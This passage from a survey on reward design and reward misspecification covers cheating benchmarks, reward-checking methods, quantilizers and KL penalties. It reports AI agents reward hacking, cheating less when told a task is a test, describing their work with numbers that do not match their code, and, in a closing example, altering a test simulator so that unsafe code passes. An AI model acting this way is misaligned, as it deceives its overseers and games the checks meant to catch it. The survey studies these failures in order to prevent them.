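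The published rates are even further removed from the training reward, because outsiders wrote the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 percent measures its behavior in Gray Swan's scenarios, not the accuracy of OpenAI's rewards. A high rate is equally ambiguous, because an agent may have learned to cheat from a faulty reward or learned the wrong goal from a correct one. Rates can also rise without further training, as they did when Vaid's agents saw a teammate cheat.

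Models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and the model cheated in 34 percent of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Fable 5.2 may have taken the sentence as a hint about what the user wanted, but either way it could cheat more often in ordinary use than in a test it recognizes.

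On peralice's unfinished benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent, whereas Gray Swan's figure for both was 4.1 percent. In some of the runs flagged as cheating, the numbers in Fable 5.2's descriptions of its work did not match the numbers in its code. The descriptions sounded honest, so peralice at first thought the automatic graders had flagged these runs by mistake.

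A flawed reward can also make a model worse without causing anything that a benchmark would count as cheating. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model got worse without breaking rules or tampering with tests, so its reward-hacking rate on a benchmark like Gray Swan's could have been zero.

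## Writing, checking and revising a reward

Benchmarks of cheating test agents after training, but developers can also look for faults in the reward itself, usually by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that this can mislead, because a good reward can produce a bad agent if the learning algorithm fails, and a bad reward can produce a good agent. Suppose a user likes outcome A best, then B, then C, but the reward ranks A first, then C, then B. An agent that can reach A will go there, so nobody notices the fault until A becomes unreachable and the agent chooses C.

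### Comparing rankings

The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, checks a reward without training an agent on it. A person ranks some sample behaviours, and a program ranks the same behaviours by their total reward. If neither ranking has ties,

coefficient = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

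The result is 1 if the rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In an example from the paper, a self-driving car's reward is 10 for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash.

| Behaviour | Average reward | Rank by reward | Person's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always completes the trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Completes 90 percent of trips and crashes on the rest | 4 | 2 | 3 |
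| Stays parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Always crashes | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four behaviours make six pairs. The rankings agree on five and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The designer can see from the reversed pair that the penalty for crashing is too small. Doubling it to 100 lowers the risky car's average to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, and the coefficient rises to 1. But a car that crashes on one trip in twenty would still average 4.5, which is more than a parked car earns. The perfect score covers only the behaviours in the sample, so Muslimani and colleagues recommend using a varied sample, for example one drawn from agents partly trained on different rewards.

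Most of Booth and colleagues' participants chose plausible numbers without working out what they add up to, and the check addresses this mistake. Muslimani and colleagues tested it on the same game, Hungry Thirsty. Eleven practitioners saw a ranking of 12 behaviours and repeatedly chose between two rewards. They picked the one that produced better agents 65 percent of the time without the coefficient and 93 percent with it. The ranking came from the game's true measure of success, so the study did not test what happens when a person ranks the behaviours wrongly.

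A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), asked another 11 practitioners to set the eight weights in a reward for Lunar Lander. All could see an expert's choices between pairs of landings and the total reward their weights gave each landing. Six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on these six rewards landed on the pad in an average of 63 percent of runs, compared with 20 percent for the other five. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

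### Measuring the distance between rewards

If developers already have a reward they trust, they can compare a new one with it directly. Gleave and colleagues' method, *EPIC*, takes two reward functions and a sample of steps in an environment, and gives a distance from 0 to 1. It first removes potential-based shaping. Because such shaping adds a bonus on arrival at a place and takes it back on departure, EPIC can cancel it by adding the discounted average reward for leaving the new place and subtracting the average reward for leaving the old one. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over the sample:

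distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Multiplying a reward by ten does not affect a correlation, so it does not change the distance either. Unrelated rewards are 0.71 apart, and opposite rewards are 1 apart.

EPIC can reveal faults that watching an agent would miss. In one small grid, two rewards had the same best route when the agent moved reliably, but the EPIC distance between them was 0.27. When the agent could slip, the best route under one of the rewards was a detour away from a cliff.

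Gleave and colleagues also prove that if a system does as well as possible on the new reward, the loss in true reward is at most

16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ),

where D is the distance and ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward at each step. K is at least 1 and grows if the sample covers the best policies' steps poorly. Suppose every true reward is 1 or −1 and γ is 0.99. A run's total must lie between −100 and 100, so the loss can never exceed 200. Even with K = 1, the bound is 1,600D, which is informative only if D is below 0.125.

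The EPIC distance between two rewards depends heavily on the sample used to compute it. Gleave and colleagues built a reward, Mirage, that matched the true reward in a maze except near one distant spot behind a wall, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal. Agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4 by the true reward, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. The EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.017 when the sample came from random movements, and less than 0.0001 when it came from an expert who went straight to the goal. A mixture of the two reached the distant spot more often and gave a distance of 0.40.

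Widening the sample can make the comparison less reliable. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that EPIC may evaluate a learned reward on steps unlike its training data, where its values are inaccurate. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object that EPIC's guarantee covers only the best policies. They propose distances that give upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss for any pair of policies. These distances depend on how the environment responds to actions, so a result for one building may not hold in another.

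EPIC is mainly useful on benchmarks, where researchers have a true reward or a stand-in learned from much more data. Elsewhere, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and putting more trust in those that cluster together. This works if the methods make independent mistakes. But several methods that learn from the same choices might all treat the same means as an end, and their rewards would then cluster together even though they share that error.

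### Asking about imagined outcomes

Ranking sample behaviours requires someone to produce them, including bad ones, which can be expensive or dangerous. The method that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues published in September 2026 uses imagined outcomes instead. After language models draft the reward's measurable features, the program creates each outcome by choosing a total for every feature within a plausible range. It then presents pairs of outcomes and uses judgments of which is better to set the features' weights.

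Suppose the reward for a lockdown policy is minus the number of critical patients per 1,000 people, minus w for every week of strict lockdown. Outcome A has 2 patients and 20 weeks, and outcome B has 6 patients and 8 weeks. A is better if 2 + 20w is less than 6 + 8w, which means w is below one third. If the program has narrowed w to either 0.1 or 0.5, asking which outcome is better will determine which value is right. The program looks for questions like this, on which the rewards that fit all earlier answers disagree most.

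The method addresses wrong weights and the effort of collecting behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested it on simulated lockdowns, insulin treatment and highway traffic, using the true reward to answer the questions. It needed no more answers than methods that learned from real runs in the simulators, and often fewer, but the main tests still used 1,000 to 2,000 each. No people took part, and the researchers acknowledge that people may struggle to judge outcomes that could never physically occur. The weights are also fixed, so the twentieth week of lockdown is penalised as much as the first unless a feature accounts for the difference.

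### Rewards that language models write

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had a language model write the whole reward as code. Their system needs a description of the task, the simulator's code and a metric that scores finished agents, such as how fast a robot runs. It then repeats three steps:

1. The language model, GPT-4, writes 16 rewards.
2. A program trains an agent on each reward and scores the agents with the metric.
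3. GPT-4 receives the best reward, along with a record of how its components and the metric changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each, generating up to 400 rewards. On 83 percent of the 29 simulated robot tasks, the resulting rewards beat those written by the experts who designed the tasks. Eureka also improved on the experts' rewards when it started from them, even when those rewards were poor. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which quantities matter but are less good at turning them into a reward.

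Later systems search more efficiently. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a tree of all its attempts, so it can return to an earlier idea. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model three roles: inventing new rewards, stabilizing good ones and combining them. On a scale where training on a bare success signal scores 0 and training on the experts' reward scores 1, R2E averaged 2.49 on six tasks and Eureka averaged 1.46. Most of the difference comes from a single task, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet and the experts' reward did badly. Without that task, R2E averages 1.36 and Eureka 1.13.

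These systems mainly solve the problem of rewards that are too rare to learn from. The metric defines success, and the system searches for the reward whose agent scores highest on it. If a developer gave Eureka the CoastRunners score as its metric, it would search for the reward that best teaches a boat to circle in the lagoon. Picking the best of dozens of rewards by their agents' scores puts optimization pressure on the metric, even though, as Chang and colleagues note, their agents never train on it directly.

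Eureka provides evidence that a metric can miss qualities people value. Ma and colleagues had a person watch a simulated humanoid run and describe what to improve, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. Twenty people then compared videos of the resulting agent with videos of one that Eureka had produced from the metric alone. A large majority preferred the agent trained with the person's feedback. It ran slightly slower but had a safer and more stable gait.

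Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, did not use a metric. Their only instruction to the system was to win a car-racing game while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten rewards and the system trained agents on five of them. A video model then compared the agents in pairs, and a person commented on the winner. The video model's choices matched those of human judges 74 percent of the time, nearly as often as the judges agreed with one another (79 percent).

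The person's comments were important. The researchers ran the whole process ten times with them, and all ten final agents stayed within limits on collisions and time off the course. Only three of ten did when a language model wrote the comments instead. With the person's comments, three of the ten agents also finished higher on average than GT Sophy, a superhuman agent with a reward that experts had refined over a long time. The limits came from GT Sophy's driving, so they are a rough substitute for judging sportsmanship.

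### Revising a reward in use

Developers can also release a system with an imperfect reward and correct it as problems appear. This can address problems nobody foresaw, provided someone notices them. For example, earlier researchers judged sportsmanship in racing games by how long cars touched one another. In Gran Turismo, Ma and colleagues found they also had to measure time off the course, because some agents gained an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts.

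Patching one loophole at a time can take many rounds. Suppose racing as intended earns 1,000 points and three loopholes earn 1,200, 1,150 and 1,100. A fully trained agent uses only the best loophole, so its developers learn about only that one. After they close it, the next agent uses the second-best. They need three patches and four training runs to get an agent that races as intended. Rewarding progress along the course might close all three loopholes at once, but only if the developers recognize what the loopholes have in common. If they start with a weak agent that finds none of them, they will see it race as intended and patch nothing. A more capable agent may then find all three after release.

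Each round also takes time and computing power. Fully training GT Sophy takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Ma and colleagues trained each trial agent for a fifth as long, or about two days. Five agents in each of four rounds took about 40 days of machine time, although they could train in parallel. Revising by hand is laborious even without training an agent. In the Lunar Lander study, practitioners changed their weights an average of 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

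A ranking check can save some training by discarding bad rewards before agents are trained on them. Ma and colleagues tried this with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, but with fewer than about 100 comparisons, it was not much better than guessing at predicting which agents would do better. Their searches produced only ten comparisons a round, so the check probably helped little. A ranking of 12 behaviours was enough in the much simpler Hungry Thirsty game, but even that amounts to 66 pairwise comparisons.

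Asking people only about uncertain outcomes makes better use of their time. Mechergui and Sreedharan's program does this by asking about states where the designer's expectations might conflict, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' program does it with imagined outcomes. Neither program can ask about something it does not represent. If no feature in a delivery robot's reward represents vases, every candidate reward will score a broken vase the same as an intact one. The program will find no disagreement and never ask about vases, even though every candidate is wrong.

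When each round of revision takes a lot of time or money, developers also have a reason to review a system less often, which can lose them the benefit that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved for frequent updates. Some harm may be irreversible by the time anyone notices it.

### Law, custom and written guides

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want machines to use law and custom to fill the gaps in a reward, as people do with contracts. A robot with no rule about vases could then infer that it should not break other people's belongings, because its community condemns it. This addresses circumstances the designer never thought of, which none of the checks on rankings or weights can reveal.

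Language models have made the proposal more practical because they absorb many norms from the text they train on. Stańczak, Hadfield and colleagues describe two weaknesses in what the models learn. Current models mostly reflect Western values, so one might suggest an evening in a bar to someone in a place where alcohol is forbidden. Norms also change, so a model trained mainly on text from before the COVID-19 pandemic could treat working from home as unprofessional. Researchers have compiled collections of social norms but, according to the paper, have barely studied whether these improve models' behaviour.

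A robot that loses reward only when it expects people to object can still do harm, because it can keep its reward by hiding what it did, such as a vase it has broken. It has to predict what people would think if they knew everything it had done.

Developers also publish guides to how their models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its guide, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness comes first, within limits the company sets. OpenAI removed much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need to use judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. This makes the guide more like law and custom, which often rely on general standards such as reasonable care.

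Anyone can read a written guide, criticize it and see when it changes. Custom is mostly unwritten and varies between communities, but it reflects what many people enforce, whereas one company decides what goes into the Model Spec. Both need interpretation. Neither "care" nor a custom of politeness settles whether a model should tell a worried user about a rare but serious illness.

A training program cannot compute a reward from such a document alone. Someone has to turn it into examples, comparisons or scores, which brings back the errors of annotators, AI judges and reward models.

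Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments show how much the conversion from description to reward can matter. They gave a language model a description of the aims of insulin treatment, like one a careful person might write. When the model wrote a reward directly from the description, the reward's ranking of sample runs had a coefficient of only 0.27 with the true reward's ranking. When the model instead used the description to choose between imagined outcomes, and the program fitted the reward's weights to those choices, the coefficient was 0.85. A much more detailed description, written by a model that had seen the true reward's code, gave similar coefficients, 0.21 and 0.84.

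The experiment used only three runs per method, and results for writing the reward directly varied widely. On one version of the traffic task, choosing between outcomes did worse than direct writing. The researchers could measure the errors because they had derived each description from a known reward, but nobody has a true reward against which to check a conversion of the Model Spec.

OpenAI is also exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter, which might help them apply the principles to cases the guide does not mention. But if developers use reinforcement learning for this, they still need a way to score the model's decisions in those cases, and a model could learn to give the right reasons without acting on them.

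## Acting on a reward known to be imperfect

Even a reward that developers have written and checked carefully will probably contain undiscovered faults. A system can limit the damage by treating the reward as uncertain, or by pursuing it only up to a point, instead of simply maximizing it. Either approach sacrifices some performance when the reward is correct.

### The written reward as evidence

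*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass. Her reward favours short routes and discourages driving on grass. After deployment, the robot encounters lava, which Alice never considered. If it optimises her reward as written, it may drive straight into the lava.

Inverse reward design makes the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants. The robot assumes that she probably chose a reward that works well in the environments she had in mind. For each candidate true reward w, it calculates

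P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(βV_w)/Z(w).

P(w) is the probability the robot gave w beforehand. V_w is the value, measured by w, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in Alice's training environment. β is higher for a designer who is better at choosing rewards, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward she could have written.

Suppose a robot thinks lava is equally likely to be harmless or worth −10 points, and Alice can write a reward with or without a lava penalty. If her training map has no lava, both rewards produce the same behaviour there, so she is equally likely to write either one, whatever she thinks of lava. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from a missing penalty and still considers it 50 percent likely to be harmless.

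Now suppose Alice's map had lava across a short route worth 10 points, with a detour worth 8. Without the lava penalty, the robot would cross the lava. If β is 1, Alice would leave the penalty out with probability e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + e⁸) = 0.88 if lava is harmless, but only 1/(1 + e⁸) = 0.0003 if crossing it loses 10 points. The missing penalty would make the robot 99.96 percent sure that lava is harmless. A robot that wrongly believes Alice tested her reward on lava will therefore confidently drive into it. A follow-up paper, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), makes explicit that the robot also needs to know which other rewards she could have written.

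The robot may still cross the lava even if it is uncertain about the reward. If it assigns a 10 percent probability to a 10-point penalty for lava, crossing is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 on average, which beats the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot draw a sample of plausible rewards and plan for the worst of them. Crossing is then worth 0, so the robot takes the detour.

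They tested this on small maps. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. When the robot had a feature that identified lava, it reliably avoided lava, while a robot that took the reward literally drove into it. In a harder version, the robot had 50 numerical measurements of each square, none of which stood for lava. The robot did almost as well when Alice's reward used those measurements directly. When her reward instead used a classifier that knew only dirt, grass and targets, every method hit lava more often, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

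In another test, the robot had two sensors that always agreed during training. On the test maps, lava registered as a target on one sensor and as grass on the other. Alice's reward relied on one sensor, but a reward that relied on the other would have worked equally well in training. The robot therefore went to a target that both sensors detected.

This caution makes the robot avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would steer clear of a giant pot of gold. In the invented example, it loses 2 points on every trip if the lava is harmless. They suggest that the robot should ask Alice about such cases.

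The method also assumes that Alice's mistakes are random, but practitioners in the Hungry Thirsty experiment mostly made the same kind of mistake, judging each situation by itself. The robot also cannot infer a true reward that is missing from its list of candidates. In the method's experiments, every candidate was a weighted sum of the robot's features.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

A system can also subtract something from the reward wherever the reward seems unreliable. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this for best-of-n sampling. From the answers that a language model generates, they choose the one with the highest

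r − λu,

where r is the learned reward, u is an estimate of its uncertainty, and λ sets the size of the discount. To estimate u, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. The network predicts badly on answers unlike those it trained on, and u is the size of its error.

Suppose one answer has a reward of 2.0 and an uncertainty of 1.5, and another has a reward of 1.6 and an uncertainty of 0.3. With λ = 0.5, their scores are 1.25 and 1.45, so the system picks the second, more familiar answer.

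Yu and colleagues tested the method with a small language model and 512 answers to each question. They trained the uncertainty estimate only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the chosen answer was correct.

| Test | Reward alone | Familiarity alone | Reward minus uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
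| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

The discount improved the results on all three tests. But choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked better than the discount on two of them, and almost as well on the third, GSM8K. Much of the gain therefore came from relying less on a reward model that was poor at these tasks. With a better reward model, the discount would do more harm, because it can reject an unusual answer that is the best one.

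Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, discounts the reward during training, more heavily when several copies of the agent's value estimate differ or when annotators disagree about the reward. In tests on grid worlds and simulated robots, this reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6 percent. Singha reports that agents still performed competitively when the reward was correct. The annotators were simulated, so the results do not show how well disagreement between real people would reveal a faulty reward.

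Neither method can detect a confident error. Singha assumes that the expected error in the reward is limited by the amount of uncertainty. Suppose five reward models, all trained on the same annotators' choices, give a persuasive but wrong answer a reward of 0.9 when its true value is 0.2. Because the models agree, Singha's method does not discount the reward. Yu and colleagues' method would also miss this error if the language model often gives such answers, because they would look familiar.

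### Quantilizers

Other methods accept the reward as written but limit how hard the system pursues it. Cross and colleagues recommend such limits instead of relying only on training to give an agent the right values. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues for limiting the agent's capability.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a reference policy, such as the actions a person might take and how likely each one is. It ranks those actions by the specified reward, keeps the top share q (the top 1 percent if q = 0.01), and picks one at random, in proportion to its reference probability.

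No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy. If harm is never negative, it follows that

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the reference policy.

Suppose a reference policy chooses at random among 1,000 plans, one of which causes a harm of 1 while the rest are harmless. Its expected harm is 0.001. If the harmful plan has the highest specified reward, a system that maximizes the reward always chooses it and causes a harm of 1. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses at random from the ten plans with the highest reward, so its expected harm is 0.1. With q = 0.1, it chooses from the top 100, so its expected harm is 0.01. The bound holds without anyone knowing which plan is harmful.

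The drawback is that the quantilizer rarely selects a plan the reference policy would almost never produce. If one reference plan in a million is brilliant, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it at most once in 10,000 attempts. The bound also offers little protection if the reference policy is itself dangerous.

The bound also weakens when a system makes a series of choices. If it quantilizes two successive actions separately with q = 0.01, a harmful pair of actions can become 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

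*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that a quantilizer's guarantee depends on the direction of the reward's errors. A quantilizer offers the best guarantee if the specified reward can overstate the true reward by any amount but understate it only by a limited amount. If it can also understate the true reward by any amount, a large hidden benefit in one reference action may cancel out a large hidden harm in another. The reference policy then looks safe on average, but a quantilizer might pick the harmful action, so only imitating the reference policy has a guarantee.

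Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks by training them to imitate the recorded human runs with the highest specified reward. In one task, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but the specified reward was for leaning forwards. An agent that maximized this reward leaned forwards and fell over. In a pinball game, the maximizing agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could score indefinitely.

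The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizing agents on all three tasks, but on two of the tasks they did somewhat worse than a system that imitated all the recorded runs. They clearly beat imitation only on the hopping robot task, and only with q = 0.01. A lack of data may be part of the reason, since the top 1 percent of the 380 pinball recordings is only about four games.

### Stopping early

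Since the true reward often rises during training before it falls, developers could try to stop near the peak. They cannot see the true reward, but *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* gives a stopping rule that requires only an upper bound on how wrong the specified reward might be.

The rule treats a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. A reward is a direction in which the policy can move. The angle between two rewards is 0° if they rank all policies in the same order and 180° if they rank them in opposite orders. Developers have to supply an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the specified reward and the true one.

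Suppose the direction of the true reward could be up to θ = 30° from that of the specified reward, and training has moved the policy as far as it can go in the specified direction, so the policy has to turn. If it turns by 50°, its new direction could be up to 80° from the true reward. That is less than 90°, so the true reward still rises. If it turns by 70°, the angle could be 100°, and the true reward might fall. Training should therefore stop once the policy has to turn by more than 90° − θ, which is 60° here. Past that angle, each unit of change in behaviour increases the specified reward by less than sin θ (here 0.5) times as much as moving straight ahead would.

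The researchers tested the rule in thousands of small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the runs without the rule, and never fell in the runs with it.

But the rule stops training as soon as any true reward within the limit might fall, even though most would continue to rise. Stopping early lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, with smaller losses when θ was small. If developers set θ too low, they may get no protection at all. The researchers suggest estimating θ by having experts judge some of the behaviour, and they recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall in the true reward is essential.

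### The KL penalty and extreme errors

Developers of language models usually limit optimization with the KL penalty. The KL divergence between a policy π and the original model π₀ is the sum, over all possible answers, of

π(answer) × log(π(answer)/π₀(answer)).

The penalty also limits improvements that the reward measures correctly. In the earlier example with three possible answers, a moderate penalty left average acceptability at 0.82, although always giving the best answer would have raised it to 0.9.

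*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the errors in the reward are *heavy-tailed*. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, so extreme errors are rare, but less rare than they would be with lighter tails.

Suppose an answer is no better than average, but the reward model overrates it by t points. If training raises the probability of that answer to 1/t, the average specified reward rises by about 1 point. The table gives the resulting KL divergence for two invented cases. In the heavy-tailed case, the answer's probability before training was 1/t³. In the light-tailed case it was e⁻ᵗ, which is far smaller when t is large.

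| Error t | New probability | KL divergence, heavy-tailed | KL divergence, light-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

When the error is heavy-tailed, the same gain in specified reward requires less KL divergence from the original model as the error becomes more extreme. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average specified reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the original model, apart from very rare answers with enormous specified rewards, and its true reward is no higher than the original model's.

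If errors are light-tailed and unrelated to an answer's true quality, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit, provided the true reward is unbounded. Developers who cap the KL divergence to be safe also limit how much the true reward can improve.

The theorem shows that these bad policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of sequences, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards, though they could search only a tiny fraction of all possible sequences. If a policy produced the best sequence from this search 1 percent of the time, its average reward would rise by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35, so the gain would not be worth the penalty.

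Light-tailed errors alone do not make optimization safe, as the falling gold scores in the overoptimization experiments illustrate. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the answers with the largest errors also tend to be worse than average, which would violate the assumption that errors are unrelated to quality. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

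Limiting the reward to a fixed range rules out extreme errors. A coding test that gives 0 or 1, for example, can never overrate a program by more than 1. But a fixed range can create a new misspecification where extremes matter. If a share-trading agent's reward stops falling beyond a certain loss, the agent has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### A penalty on where behaviour leads

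*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, proposes two changes to the KL penalty. One is to compare two policies' *occupancy measures*, meaning how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. The usual penalty compares the actions that the policies choose in the same situation, so it can miss small changes that add up, such as giving a patient with diabetes slightly less insulin every time until their blood sugar is far outside the healthy range.

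The other change is to replace KL divergence with χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which penalizes making rare behaviour more likely much more heavily. If a behaviour becomes 100 times as likely, KL divergence weights it by log 100 = 4.6, and χ² divergence by 100 − 1 = 99. In the heavy-tailed example above, the χ² divergence would be about 10, 100 and 1,000, so the penalty would rise instead of fall as the exploited error became more extreme.

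The new penalty comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the specified and the true reward over the situations and actions of a base policy, such as typical human driving. If gains are measured in standard deviations of each reward under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (specified gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

Suppose r is 0.8 and the specified reward rises by 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the true reward might fall.

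The researchers tested the penalties in five settings. Three were simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment that Pan and colleagues had also used. Here, though, the true reward for insulin treatment was the patient's health, and the specified reward put too much weight on cost. The fourth was a small game in which a robot waters tomatoes but gets extra specified reward for standing where all the tomatoes appear watered. The fifth was a language model, with a larger reward model providing the "true" reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, in thousands for traffic and insulin.

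| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomatoes | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Trained with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | 16.94 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

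Without a penalty, training made every policy worse than the base policy. The χ² penalty on occupancy beat the usual KL penalty in all five settings, though only slightly for the language model. Each run of that model is a single answer, which makes comparing occupancy equivalent to the usual comparison, so the two penalties differed only in using χ² or KL divergence. The researchers expect occupancy to matter more for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

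The bottom row gives an idea of how much improvement the penalty prevents. In the traffic and insulin simulations, training with the χ² penalty still achieved about 85 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation it achieved only 11 percent, probably because good policies there were very different from the base policy.

These results are also somewhat optimistic, because the table shows each penalty at the strength that did best on the true reward. Developers would have to choose a strength without knowing the true reward. The χ² penalty on occupancy did well over a wider range of strengths than the usual KL penalty, which would make that choice easier.

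Staying close to a base policy helps only if the reward is reasonably accurate for what that policy commonly does. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this in a small mathematical model with a few possible outputs. One method in the model represents changing a prompt instead of retraining, and it can shift the outputs' probabilities only by a limited amount. When the specified reward overrated rare, poor outputs, this method raised the true reward from 0.31 to 0.60. Under more flexible optimization, the true reward reached 0.67 but then fell to 0.40. When the specified reward instead overrated an output that was already common, the limited method lowered the true reward to 0.04, while the specified reward reached 0.87. Developers could find such a fault by having people carefully check a sample of ordinary outputs, provided those people do not make the same mistake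 as the reward.

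## Whether a complete reward is possible

Developers would not need to limit optimization if they could write a complete reward. People who doubt that a complete reward is possible may mean that a reward can never be exact, that it can never be safe, or that making it safe would never be worth the effort. Any of these claims can be true while the others are false.

A reward can express a closed task exactly, as a reward of 1 for each step without hunger does for the Hungry Thirsty task and a reward for winning does for chess. It is much more plausible that no exact reward exists for a system that should respect everything people care about. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many edge cases open. They add that even one person's preferences are rarely consistent enough for any single measure to match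 them.

Maier and colleagues also argue that even an exact reward would not produce a system that maximizes it. Suppose the best conceivable policy scores 100. The best policy that a network of the chosen size can represent might score 98. The policy that looks best on the training data might score 95 in actual use, and the training procedure might stop at one that scores 93. They argue that every realistic system has gaps of this kind.

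A shortfall of seven points may be harmless, so Maier and colleagues use Goodhart's law to argue that an inexact reward is unsafe. Whether strong optimization helps or harms depends partly on how common extreme errors in the reward are compared with extreme true values, and nobody can measure this in advance for human preferences. They consider harm the plausible default because errors can grow along any dimension the reward leaves out. They therefore call for a principled limit on optimization, such as stopping training early or using a smaller network.

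This is a judgement about what is likely, and the limited evidence is mixed. Kwa and colleagues found mostly light-tailed scores in the two open reward models they examined, but light tails alone do not make optimization safe.

### How much a safe reward must contain

In March 2026 Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy published a mathematical argument that a safe reward may need to contain a prohibitive amount of information. One of their examples is a coding agent that tries to reduce power outages. Most outages occur when sensor readings cross a safety threshold and trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator that tests its code so that the code still passes. Together, these changes could cause a catastrophic blackout. The designer could forbid either trick after noticing it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

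In their model, the designer fixes a reward before the agent learns about its environment. The reward depends only on the *outcome*, which is everything the agent observes over the run. The agent then learns exactly how its actions affect outcomes and chooses the policy with the highest average specified reward.

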